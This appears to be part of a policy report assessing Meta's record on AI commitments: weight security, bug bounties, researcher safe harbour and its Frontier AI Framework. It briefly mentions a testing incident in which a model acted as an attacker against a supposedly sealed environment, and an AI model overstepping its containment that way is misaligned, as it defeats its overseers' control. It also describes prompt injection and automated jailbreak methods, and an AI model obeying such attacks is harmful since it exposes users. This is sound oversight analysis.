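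Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model that was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. He wanted models to be open enough for people to understand the risks but not so open that the risks were easy to exploit. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, also noted that bad actors would use the files while careful researchers obeyed the licence. It cited a Stanford group that had built a model called Alpaca from LLaMA and was withholding the weights while it talked to Meta. It concluded, however, that openness did more good than restriction.

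When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it let companies as well as researchers download the weights if they accepted its licence, which listed prohibited uses, and it set up an email address for reporting violations. Meta no longer tried to choose who could hold the weights and instead set rules for their use. Whether or not the leak prompted this change, leaks after release were no longer a problem because nearly anyone could get the weights from Meta.

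The measures in pledge 3 would probably not have prevented the LLaMA leak. Insider threat programmes and secure environments cover a company's own staff and computers, but Meta had sent copies of LLaMA to outside researchers, and one of those copies is the most likely source of the leak. The pledge is unclear on whether weights shared with selected outsiders still count as unreleased. If they do, sharing them is hard to reconcile with the promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it. Otherwise, the pledge stops protecting them as soon as the first researcher receives a copy.

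### The alleged leak of Llama 3.1 405B

A second possible leak came after Meta had signed both sets of commitments. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, published the day Meta released Llama 3.1, reported that the 405B model had allegedly leaked the day before on the model-hosting site Hugging Face and then became available through 4chan. The newsletter treated the leak as an accident.

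If the report is accurate, this was an unauthorized release of weights that the pledge covered, at least if the scope clause fixes the frontier at its July 2023 level. The practical harm would have been very small, since Meta published the model the next day and had presumably finished its safety tests. The early release would still suggest a weak point for open developers, who must upload their weights to outside platforms before a launch. But one unconfirmed report of an early upload is poor evidence about the rest of Meta's security.

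### What Meta has disclosed

AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)* (2023) dates Meta's overview to 20 October 2023. Meta therefore had only 13 weeks to act on pledge 3, which may explain why it mostly made promises. The overview's passage on the pledge repeats it almost word for word, including the comparison with trade secrets, and adds no detail about how Meta would carry it out.

The more informative passage describes Meta's AI work in general, in the present tense. Meta wrote that its computing environments were actively managed and physically secure, and that it had several insider threat programmes. Protection varied with the sensitivity of the project, ranging from open research on public data to proprietary models used in consumer products. Meta did not indicate where on this scale it would place a powerful model that it planned to publish in a few months. This is the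 most important case for an open developer, because the model would be secret only until its release.

Meta scored zero on the last three parts of the weight security pledge. Wang and colleagues found that Meta had not specifically described how it secures the weights of its Llama models, and that it had stated an intention to detect insider threats without evidence that it had done so. The second finding is somewhat harsh, since Meta claimed to have insider threat detection programmes already. But that claim covered its AI computing in general, and the researchers were equally strict with Inflection, which got no point for limiting access because it mentioned data and code but not weights.

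Meta's next relevant document was its February 2025 safety framework, which sorts models by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe and sets a short security rule for each level.

| Risk level | Who may have access | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A small number of experts | Protection against hacking and theft, as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| High | A core research team | Protection against hacking and theft |
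| Moderate | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model |

This goes further than the overview because it bases access on how dangerous a model is, and an auditor could check the rule that only a core team may use a high-risk model. But "protection against hacking" could describe almost any security programme. The wording for critical models also lets Meta consider cost when deciding how well to protect them.

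Other developers' policies were more specific about the attackers they aimed to stop. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that in the policies it originally compared, developers committed to protecting weights against increasingly sophisticated attackers as their models became more capable. Meta's rules restrict access to fewer people at each higher level, but they don't specify which attackers its defences should withstand.

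### RAND's security levels

The most widely used measure of weight security comes from RAND, a US research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways someone could steal a model's weights and defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
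| 1 | Amateurs using widely available tools |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state intelligence services carrying out standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching level 5 would take years and require help from national security agencies. Their more urgent advice, which overlaps heavily with pledge 3, was that developers should keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and run insider threat programmes. A company that carried out the pledge thoroughly would be working towards level 3, the first level that covers insider threats.

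Meta's statements are too general to place it on this scale. A company at any level could have managed systems and physical security. Meta also says it has insider threat programmes, which suggests that it was working on the problems level 3 covers, but not that it had solved them. Given its size and years of experience protecting the data of billions of users, Meta very likely reaches level 2 for its most valuable systems. Neither the overview nor the security rules in the 2025 framework supports the conclusion that it could stop a determined insider or a state.

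Companies can use this scale publicly. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended RAND levels for particular dangerous capabilities. These are the levels the company thinks it needs and don't prove it has reached them, but they give outsiders a target for judging later disclosures. Meta could do the same without describing any of its defences.

### The case for secrecy

Meta has good reason not to publish every detail of how it protects its weights, because a description of where they are, who can approve access and what triggers an alarm would help an attacker plan a theft. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could make the weights less safe.

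But this doesn't justify disclosing nothing, since five of the 16 companies earned at least one point for weight security.

| Company | Security practices for weights | Insider threat programme | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |

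These six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time of the scoring, and Meta was the only one that scored no points. The others' disclosures would give little help to someone trying to steal model weights. Microsoft, for instance, said it controlled access to its AI technology and logged requests so that it could spot unusual ones, which a thief would already expect of a large software company.

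Anthropic later disclosed more when it tightened its security in May 2025. It reported having more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on how quickly data could leave its systems. It also acknowledged in its policy that this standard did not aim to stop state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company. Publishing this limit lets governments and customers know what protection they can count on.

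A company can also show its defences to an outside auditor who publishes only a conclusion. Meta has agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. If they examine weight security, they could establish whether Meta keeps pledge 3 without revealing anything useful to a thief.

### Why the pledge matters more for Muse Spark

Pledge 3 mattered for the Llama models during the months between training and release, but it matters for the hosted Muse Spark models for as long as their weights exist. Meta's argument that the Muse Spark models are safe also depends on Meta keeping the pledge.

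Meta rated Muse Spark high risk without its safeguards and moderate or lower with them. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring, and would then have a model that Meta itself rates high risk.

Under the 2025 framework, if Meta set a hosted model's security according to its risk rating after safeguards, the model could fall under the flexible rule for moderate risk, even though a stolen copy would be as dangerous as a model Meta had classed as high risk. Security should follow the model's rating without safeguards, since that is the version a thief would get. An open developer might easily overlook this, because an open release gives the public the weights anyway and leaves only one rating to consider.

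People are also no longer the only theft risk. Nevo and colleagues wrote mainly about human attackers, but in the testing incident that Meta disclosed in August 2026, the attacker was a model. The incident is not evidence that anyone could have taken Meta's weights, but it shows that a developer can wrongly believe a test environment is sealed. A secure environment for a model that can hack must contain the model as well as keep thieves out.

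### Verdict

**Meta's adherence to Pledge 3, on protecting unreleased weights, is not verifiable.** Meta's 2023 overview mostly repeats the pledge, and its 2025 framework sets rules for access without showing that the company follows them. More detail on how Meta guards the Muse weights, or an auditor's finding, could settle whether Meta keeps the pledge.

There is no good evidence that Meta broke the pledge either. The LLaMA leak happened before Meta signed, and the alleged leak of Llama 3.1 405B is unconfirmed. Meta could also argue that the pledge never covered its weights because none of its models led the industry. That would be a poor defence for Muse Spark, since Meta assumes in its safety case for the model that nobody outside the company has the weights.

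## Rewarding outsiders who report flaws

Pledge 3 keeps attackers away from a company's models, while pledge 4 encourages well-meaning outsiders to look for flaws that an attacker might use. In the White House text, the companies accept that their systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming", and they promise to do one of two things about it:

- set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" that encourage people to disclose weaknesses responsibly, "such as unsafe behaviors"
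- include AI systems in a bug bounty that the company already runs

The White House promise gives companies two alternatives, and only the first mentions unsafe behaviours. It covers systems within the scope clause. The Seoul commitments contain a shorter version, which refers to encouraging outsiders to find and report issues and vulnerabilities but doesn't mention bounties.

### Security flaws and unsafe behaviours

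A security flaw lets someone do what a system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another user's data or running their own code on the company's servers. An unsafe behaviour is a harmful output from the model itself, such as instructions for making a weapon, and a user can get it without breaking into anything.

Some problems are both bad behaviour and security flaws. If hidden text on a web page makes an assistant write something rude, that is bad behaviour, but if it makes the assistant forward the user's email to a stranger, that is also a security flaw.

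Bounty programmes often pay only for the first kind. Developers also differ widely in whether and how they acknowledge AI-specific flaws, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025).

Companies have practical reasons to favour reports of security flaws over reports of harmful answers. An engineer can usually reproduce a data leak, trace it to a piece of code and fix it. A harmful answer may appear once in fifty attempts, and the company and the reporter may disagree about how harmful it is. The usual remedy is more training, which won't block every prompt that produces the answer. Harmful answers are also easy to produce in bulk, so a company that paid for each one would get more reports than it could read.

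A company can solve the last problem by paying only for the worst cases. By the end of 2024, Anthropic had an invitation-only bounty for model safety, which it had expanded to cover universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes them as the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak.

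### What Meta pays for

Meta started its bug bounty in 2011, so signing the pledge could only change what the programme covered. Meta opened its generative AI features to the programme's researchers in 2023, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), but did not specify which flaws in its language models counted until 2024. That year, it invited reports of "integral privacy or security issues", such as attacks that extract a model's training data.

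Meta's rules contained almost the same sentence in April 2026, even though the company had moved from Llama 3 to Muse Spark, a far more capable model. The rules list the website meta.ai as an eligible target and direct other feedback on the models to separate channels. They exclude spam, denial-of-service attacks and most faults in other companies' apps that connect to Meta's technology. Meta also lists open source as in scope on the programme's front page.

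Meta's *Payout guidelines* include a group of four awards that appear to be for AI products. The table below combines them with the rules.

| What an outsider finds | Meta's maximum award |
|---|---|
| A way to read users' private content | $130,000 |
| A way to read sensitive internal Meta data | $30,000 |
| A way to trigger dangerous actions or change sensitive data | $20,000 |
| Prompt smuggling, which generally means hiding instructions to a model inside other material | $5,000 |
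| A way to extract a model's training data | In scope, no separate amount |
| A prompt that makes the model give harmful advice | Not covered |
| Evidence that the model discriminates | Not covered |

The minimum award is $500. Meta offers up to $300,000 for breaking into Private Processing, the sealed computing environment it built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages, but only invited researchers can take part. The sums are large, but under the published guidelines a researcher who found a reliable way to get weapons advice out of Muse Spark would earn nothing.

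Meta publishes totals for the whole programme but not for AI. In 2024 it received nearly 10,000 reports and paid a little over $2.3 million for nearly 600 of them, or about $4,000 each. By late May 2026 it had paid $2.0 million that year and $28.0 million since 2011. Meta wrote only that it had received "several impactful reports" on generative AI. Outsiders can't tell how many there were or what Meta changed in response.

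### One point out of two

Wang and colleagues scored the pledge's two options as separate indicators. Meta earned the point for including AI systems in its existing bug bounty but not the one for establishing bounties, contests or prizes. Adobe got the same scores, and the researchers explained that it had extended an old bounty to its AI products but had not set up a new one. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned both points, and eight of the 16 companies earned neither.

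This scoring is hard to reconcile with the pledge's text, which asks for one option or the other. When the researchers quoted the second option for an indicator, they replaced the "or" with an ellipsis, which turned a choice into two duties. If either option were enough for full marks, Meta would have 21 of 30 indicators overall, and the average for this pledge would rise from 34% to 50%.

The pledge is about weaknesses that survive red-teaming, and red-teaming under pledge 1 looks largely for dangerous behaviour. Meta's programme excludes most of that behaviour, so it does little to catch what the testers missed. This is a better objection to Meta's record than the missing second point. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar criticism of OpenAI in 2024, when Transformer reported his view that its bounty fell short because it excluded problems with the models themselves. Almost a year after the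 first companies signed, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few of them had lived up to this commitment.

On this stricter view, Meta would do slightly better than OpenAI did, because it accepts reports of training data leaking from a model. But that view requires reading "unsafe behaviors" into an option that doesn't contain those words. A bug bounty normally means a programme for security flaws, and the drafters let companies rely on their existing programmes.

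Meta could also claim to have used the first option, because it supplied a model to the DEF CON challenge in August 2023, a contest for finding unsafe behaviours. But that was a single event, and Wang and colleagues counted it as red-teaming.

### Reporting a problem with Llama

The use policy that Meta publishes with its Llama models lists four places to send a report: a GitHub page for faults in the model, a web form for risky output, the bug bounty for security problems, and an email address for violations of the policy. Only the bug bounty offers money. Pledge 4 was meant to give researchers an incentive to report unsafe behaviour, but the web form, which is the natural place to report it, offers none.

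One outsider, Adam Jones, tested whether these channels work. For *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?* (February 2024), he reviewed the companies' procedures and sent them test reports. He looked at ordinary security flaws and at what he called model vulnerabilities, a broad category that includes jailbreaks, bias and the potential for misuse.

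Meta scored 14 out of 20, which put it sixth of the 16 organisations in his table. Google and NVIDIA scored 20, Microsoft 18, Anthropic 13 and OpenAI 12. Jones calculated that a company could get 17 points, three more than Meta scored, just by listing a contact email and answering the messages it received. He also found that companies did better when they handled both kinds of report through one procedure, whereas Meta handles them separately.

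His review is now more than two years old, and one reader pointed out that he had not tracked whether companies offered bounties. The review is good evidence of how easy it was to reach Meta, but it doesn't establish whether Meta rewarded anyone for reporting flaws.

People can also earn money outside Meta's programme for breaking Llama's safeguards. 0DIN, a bounty programme Mozilla set up for AI models, lists three Llama models. This may well lead to useful discoveries, but Meta pledged to provide the reward itself.

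### Legal protection for testers

A researcher who tries to make a model misbehave usually has to break the company's terms of use. The company can then close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. The White House text doesn't address this. But the UK government's 2023 guidance, which Meta answered with its overview of safety policies, called for legal protection for security researchers.

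*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to good-faith researchers who follow their disclosure rules. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue these researchers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts, or would at least offer a transparent appeal. Both would cover research into security flaws and any output that the company's usage policy forbids.

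At the time, Meta's protection covered only security research, and Meta kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought this discretion was the most important thing to change, because a promise that the company can interpret as it likes does little to reassure a nervous researcher. They also found no sign that Meta let people appeal after it closed their accounts.

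Little had changed by May 2026. Meta's *Terms & conditions* for the bounty authorise people to test the security of the listed products, waive conflicting terms of service for that purpose, and rule out lawsuits under the two American laws that worry researchers most, on computer fraud and the circumvention of copyright protections. Meta also promises to say publicly that a researcher's work was authorised if someone else sues. But Meta still decides "in its sole discretion" whether the person complied, and the authorisation still concerns security, so it does not clearly cover testing whether Muse Spark will write hate speech.

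OpenAI went further. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still thought the wording was somewhat ambiguous.

Open release solves much of this problem. Longpre and colleagues observed that independent testers concentrated on Llama 2 and OpenAI's models, and that Llama was popular because testers could run it on their own machines, with no account for Meta to close. Meta can still end a user's right to the model under its licence, but in practice a researcher with a copy is fairly safe. Meta now offers its best models only through its own services, so the gaps in its legal protection for researchers matter more for Muse Spark than they did for Llama.

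### A report on a hosted product

In late December 2024 Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security company AppSecure, noticed that Meta AI let users edit an earlier prompt to get a new response. TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched* explains that Meta's servers gave each prompt and its response an identifying number. When Hodkasia changed the number, the servers sent him another person's prompt and response. According to AppSecure, the software never checked whether the person requesting a prompt or response owned it.

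He reported this to Meta, which deployed a fix on 24 January 2025 and paid him $10,000, about two and a half times the programme's average award for 2024. The fix protected every user at once because they all used the same servers. Pledge 4 worked as intended in this case, but the flaw was in ordinary web code and could have appeared in a site without AI.

Meta also decides what counts as a flaw. In June 2025 people noticed that the Meta AI app was displaying users' conversations in a public feed, often without the users realising they had shared them. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) reports that Meta insisted this was not a bug. Many users would have found the public feed as alarming as the bug named in that title, but only in the case of the bug did the software fail to work as Meta had designed it.

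### A report on an open model

Six days after Meta signed the White House commitments, Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated method for bypassing a model's refusals. They had tested it on Llama 2's chat model, among others, and shared early results with Meta and three other developers before publishing.

Meta could use a report like this to train its next model or improve its Llama Guard filter, but not to repair copies that people had already downloaded. A careful developer could switch to a better model when one came out, but an attacker would keep the flawed one. Warning everyone who runs a Llama model also means publishing the flaw, which reveals it to attackers.

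Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a partial remedy: a standard report form and a central body that would notify every affected company of each flaw. The paper found that people who discover a flaw often tell one developer and overlook the others. The proposal would help the many companies that build on Llama, which may never hear about flaws reported to Meta, and would go beyond the warnings that Frontier Model Forum members exchange.

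For open models, a bounty after release mostly helps Meta improve the next version. A bounty before release would achieve far more, because Meta would still have the only copies and could fix them. Meta already runs private bounty tracks where experienced researchers test unreleased features. A few weeks before releasing a model, it could give the same researchers the weights and offer prizes for finding unsafe behaviours. It would have to trust them not to leak the weights, as someone did with the first LLaMA in 2023.

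Meta can fairly argue, as it did when it released Llama 2, that open release encourages outsiders to look for flaws, and probably does so more effectively than a bounty, given how much research Llama has attracted. But the pledge also covers responsible disclosure, and someone who breaks a downloaded model has no particular reason to tell Meta.

### Verdict

**Meta met Pledge 4, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.** The pledge allows a company to include its AI systems in an existing bug bounty. Meta did so in 2023 and published rules for its language models a year later. It has paid at least one substantial award for a flaw in an AI product. This conclusion follows from an ordinary reading of the pledge and doesn't depend on how the scope clause is interpreted.

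The pledge asked for less than its heading suggests. Meta pays nothing for reports of the unsafe behaviours the White House used as its example, and its legal protection doesn't clearly cover people who look for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown that a company can pay for reports of the most dangerous of these behaviours without attracting large numbers of trivial ones.

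## The safety framework published before the Paris summit

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, eight and a half months after signing.

Several other companies finished their frameworks at about the same time. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that week, predicted that companies wanting to look as if they were keeping the commitments would publish similar documents. METR had compared only three such policies in August 2024, but its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by March 2025. Ten came from the 16 companies that had first signed in Seoul, and METR noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung. It named none from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu,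 so Meta did better than at least some of its fellow signatories at meeting the deadline.

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the newsroom post that accompanied the framework, linked it directly to the Seoul promise. The framework's introduction also uses the Seoul definition of the models it covers, those that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its glossary defines frontier AI as models that "exceed" the most advanced ones. A model that only equals the best available therefore meets the first definition but not the second. This matters for Meta because it had described Llama 3.1 as a rival to the best closed models, not as better than them.

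### From catastrophic outcomes to risk levels

Meta started its framework with the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to what a model would have to do to help cause them, whereas most developers start with dangerous abilities that a model might acquire. Meta argued that the list of disasters would stay fairly stable while models' abilities changed, and that an ability alone is a poor guide to danger because people can use it to help or to harm.

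To be on Meta's list, an outcome must meet four criteria:

- **Plausible**: Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic**: the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new**: nobody can currently bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable**: people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

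Six outcomes met all four criteria, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta wrote one or two threat scenarios describing how someone might use a model to cause it.

| Outcome | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated break-in to a company network that follows best security practice | A model carries out the whole attack, for much less than criminals charge or in a short time |
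| Cyber 2: automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through long-running scams | A model runs entire scams, from gaining a victim's trust to moving the money |
| Chemical and biological 1: known medium-impact weapons spread to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups learn enough to succeed at complex work, or can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures |
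| Chemical and biological 2: high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, spread to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group produces such an agent at scale, or improves a lesser one to match it |
| Chemical and biological 3: highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources develops a novel agent meaningfully faster |

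Meta wrote that these outcomes did not reflect what its models could do at the time. It listed examples of abilities a model would need for each scenario, but withheld the detailed steps while it worked out how to balance transparency and security.

The framework then takes a model through four stages:

1. **Planning.** Meta sets out the abilities, uses and computing needs it expects, and picks a "reference class" of comparable models from its own and other companies' work. If it expects the model to go well beyond the frontier, it looks for new threats in advance.
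2. **Early tests.** On a first checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), Meta looks for the abilities that each scenario requires. If they are missing, training continues and Meta keeps watching.
3. **Deeper tests.** If the abilities are present, Meta tests whether the model would enable the scenario itself. It may run uplift studies, which help it tell high risk from moderate.
4. **Decision.** Meta assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards.

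The results place a model at one of three levels.

| Level | Meta's definition, in brief | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards any threat scenario | Release |
| High | Significant uplift towards a scenario, without enabling any scenario in full | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development |

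The framework's "do not release" rule for high-risk models is ambiguous. In the glossary, Meta uses "release" for every way of giving access to a model, including putting it in Meta's own products. But elsewhere Meta promises only not to release a high-risk model "externally", a word the glossary reserves for giving a model to outside partners or the public. On the narrower reading, Meta could put a high-risk model in WhatsApp without breaking the rule.

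### One scenario at all three levels

Cyber 1 shows how the levels differ. The target is a company with fully patched software and multi-factor authentication, which asks users for more than a password. The model would have to get into the network, find sensitive data, gain higher privileges, move between machines, and then steal the data or hold the company to ransom. For example, Meta says the model would need to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional.

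A model that solves easy challenges but fails most of the hard ones counts as **moderate** risk. It lacks a necessary ability, so Meta continues training and testing it. If a later version does well enough to justify an uplift study, but attackers who use it do no better than those who don't, it still counts as moderate and Meta may publish its weights. Llama 3.1 405B had roughly this profile in Meta's 2024 tests, before the framework existed.

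**High risk.** Suppose a model finds weak points and gains higher privileges much faster than attackers could with existing tools, but fails when it has to move from one machine to the next. It gives significant uplift on key parts of the attack but can't complete it. Meta limits access to a core research team and does not release the model until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

The safeguards depend heavily on how Meta plans to release the model. If Meta hosts it, the company can refuse hacking requests and block suspicious accounts. Neither measure works once Meta publishes the weights. For an open release, Meta would need to weaken the hacking ability itself in a way that users couldn't easily reverse, and the framework does not describe how it would do this.

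**Critical.** Suppose a third model carries out the whole attack alone, at a fraction of the black-market price, and no existing tool can do the same. Meta pauses development and works through a set procedure:

- It tries to reduce the risk to moderate.
- It looks for any other barrier between the scenario and the catastrophe.
- If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework to cover that barrier, and assesses the model again.
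- If it finds none, it stops developing the model until it has adequate safeguards.

The third step allows Meta to rewrite its framework after a model has crossed a risk threshold, and the model can then drop from critical to high. Development could resume, but Meta still may not release a high-risk model, which limits the loophole. The step would be hard to use in Cyber 1, because the scenario is almost identical to the outcome and leaves little room for another barrier. It would matter more for weapons, where a group that has mastered the laboratory work may still be unable to get the materials or deliver the agent.

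Meta treats each scenario as a necessary step towards a catastrophe, and infers that a model that can't enable the scenario can't be used to cause the catastrophe. That follows only if the catastrophe can't happen without the scenario. Cyber 1 requires complete automation, but a criminal could do one difficult step by hand and leave the rest to the model, and the company would still lose its data. The high level should cover such a model, since it would give significant uplift, but the critical level would not.

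The early tests have a similar problem because they check whether a model has *all* the abilities a scenario needs. For improving a biological agent, Meta's examples are doctoral-level expertise and the use of biological design software, but a skilled group could run the software itself and need only the expertise from the model. Meta says it prepares models for testing with the tools a particular attacker might add, which would largely solve the problem if done well.

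### What "uniquely enable" means

Whether a model counts as critical depends mostly on the word "uniquely". In the glossary, Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome" and adds that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

This test measures the difference one model makes, so the same model could get three different results for Cyber 1, depending on what else exists.

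| What attackers can already use | Does the new model uniquely enable the attack? |
|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | Yes |
| A rival's hosted model, whose safeguards attackers sometimes get past | Unclear |
| An equally capable model with open weights | No |

The middle case matters most for Meta, whose models have usually been somewhat behind the best hosted ones. Meta could argue that a determined criminal would manage the attack with a rival's model. But attackers using that model would have to keep defeating its safeguards and risk losing their accounts, while published weights would give each of them a dependable copy. A sensible reading would treat the open release as making the difference, though the definition doesn't settle this. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, raised the question of another model and called it unclear how to interpret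 "uniquely".

In the third case, the model is not critical, but by the letter of the definitions it is not high either, because Meta defines a high-risk model as one that does *not* enable any scenario in full, and this model does. It could even be moderate, because Meta measures uplift against "existing resources", which in its glossary include existing AI models, and the new model gives attackers almost nothing extra compared with an equally capable open model. Meta could then release a model able to break into a well-defended company by itself, on the grounds that another developer had already released one.

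The definitions also make it hard to separate the top two levels, high and critical. If a hundred groups each tried to make a weapon, a model might let three more of them succeed. The model would raise the groups' average chance of success, which suggests high risk. But those three groups would have failed without it, which suggests critical risk. Meta doesn't specify whether the definitions refer to attackers in general or to any single attacker.

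#### The case for a relative test

The argument for comparing a model with what is already available, which Meta had also made for its Llama 3 uplift studies, makes sense when an equally dangerous model is already public. Meta also wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model just because it has a certain ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the related point that thresholds based on abilities alone may miss how people would use a system after release. It describes tests of whether a model could "uniquely enable" a scenario as one emerging approach.

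Meta's baseline, however, changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes between thresholds that measure risk against a fixed point in the past and thresholds that measure the marginal risk a new model adds. The excerpts METR collected show companies using both.

| Company | What it compares a model with |
|---|---|
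| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Online resources at their 2023 level |
| Google DeepMind, for help with high-impact cyberattacks | AI technology and tools of 2024 |
| Amazon, for weapons and cyberattacks | Other publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Meta, for all scenarios | Existing resources, including existing AI models |

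Suppose, for example, that an attacker's chance of success with today's tools is 1%, and that a company holds back any model that at least doubles the chance. Five models appear in succession, and each multiplies the chance by 1.8. If the company compares each model only with the one before, it releases all five, and the chance rises to about 19%. A company that kept the original 1% as its baseline would have held back the second model.

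Amazon's baseline can drift in the same way as Meta's, but its threshold is much easier to reach. A model reaches it by providing "material uplift" over existing tools, while Meta's threshold requires the model to be the one factor without which an attack would not happen.

The "net new" criterion adds to the drift. Meta wrote that it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria, and an outcome stops being net new once any public tool makes it achievable. Meta could then take that outcome off the list, and the framework would require no testing in the area where the danger had become real. The text permits this, though a company following the framework in good faith would probably not do it.

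The order in which companies release their models also affects the result. If two developers build the first models capable of Cyber 1, both models are critical until one developer publishes its weights, after which the other's model is not. Under a test like this, the least cautious developer can set the standard for the rest.

In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the company's main test and excluded general-purpose AI from the existing tools used to judge whether an outcome is net new.

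### The framework against the Seoul text

Meta's document covers most of what the eight Seoul paragraphs ask for. The gaps are mainly in how far outsiders could check its judgements.

| Seoul paragraph | Requirement | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Satisfied |
| II | Set thresholds, explain them and give examples | Satisfied |
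| II | Make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold | Partly satisfied |
| III | Explain how safeguards, including security for unreleased weights, will keep risks below the thresholds | Partly satisfied |
| IV | Refuse to develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't bring the risk down | Satisfied |
| V | Keep investing in these abilities | Satisfied |
| VI | Assign roles and responsibilities | Partly satisfied |
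| VI | Provide sufficient resources | Absent |
| VII | Report publicly on how the company carries out the commitments | Partly satisfied |
| VIII | Explain outsiders' role in assessing risks | Satisfied |
| VIII | Explain outsiders' role in checking that the company follows its framework | Absent |

**Assessment (I).** The four stages run from planning to the release decision, which covers what paragraph I asks for before release. Meta gave no fixed schedule, saying only that it "typically" repeats its evaluations as a model nears or completes training. Its plans for after release are weaker. Meta planned to observe its models in use and said it "may choose" to reassess some of them if the framework changed.

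**Thresholds (II).** Meta explained its approach at length, and its eight scenarios are the kind of specific example that paragraph II calls for. Some include something measurable, such as a flaw that expert teams would need a month to find. But under the Seoul text, it also "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and only Meta's leadership could do that. Meta accurately explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation can't yet supply definitive numbers for uplift, so experts judge it and senior staff approve the result. Two careful people could therefore look at the same test results, place a model at different levels, and both be consistent with the framework.

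The Seoul text also calls for input on thresholds from trusted parties, including home governments as appropriate. Meta said that governments and outside experts were among those who informed its threat modelling, but not whether any of them helped set the thresholds. Under Paragraph II, thresholds should also match international agreements. The framework's main text names no such agreements, although its weapons outcomes do not appear to conflict with the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons.

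**Safeguards (III).** Meta's examples of safeguards are further training, misuse filters, sanctions checks, country blocks, and staged release, which gives others time to prepare. Only staged release clearly still helps after Meta publishes a model's weights, and it only delays full access. Since Meta is committed to open release, it should have explained how it would keep an open model below its thresholds. The framework's rules for securing unreleased weights are vague.

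**Refusal (IV).** The best part of the framework is Meta's clear promise not to release a high-risk model and to stop developing a critical one if it found no adequate safeguards. Meta's policy was one of only seven, out of the twelve METR compared, that contained conditions for halting development. But the promise takes effect only when Meta itself decides that a model has reached one of these risk levels.

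**Investment (V).** Meta promised further work on evaluations, safeguards, and the monitoring of open models after release. It also cited CyberSecEval, a set of hacking tests it had already published. It gave no budget or timetable, but paragraph V doesn't require either.

**Accountability (VI).** The framework refers to a "leadership team" and "senior-level decision-makers" but names no specific posts. It doesn't specify who would have the authority to stop a release, or whether that person would also be responsible for shipping the product. It also doesn't mention any staff or money set aside for the work. METR still counted accountability as present in Meta's policy because it checked whether a policy expressed an intention to have some form of oversight.

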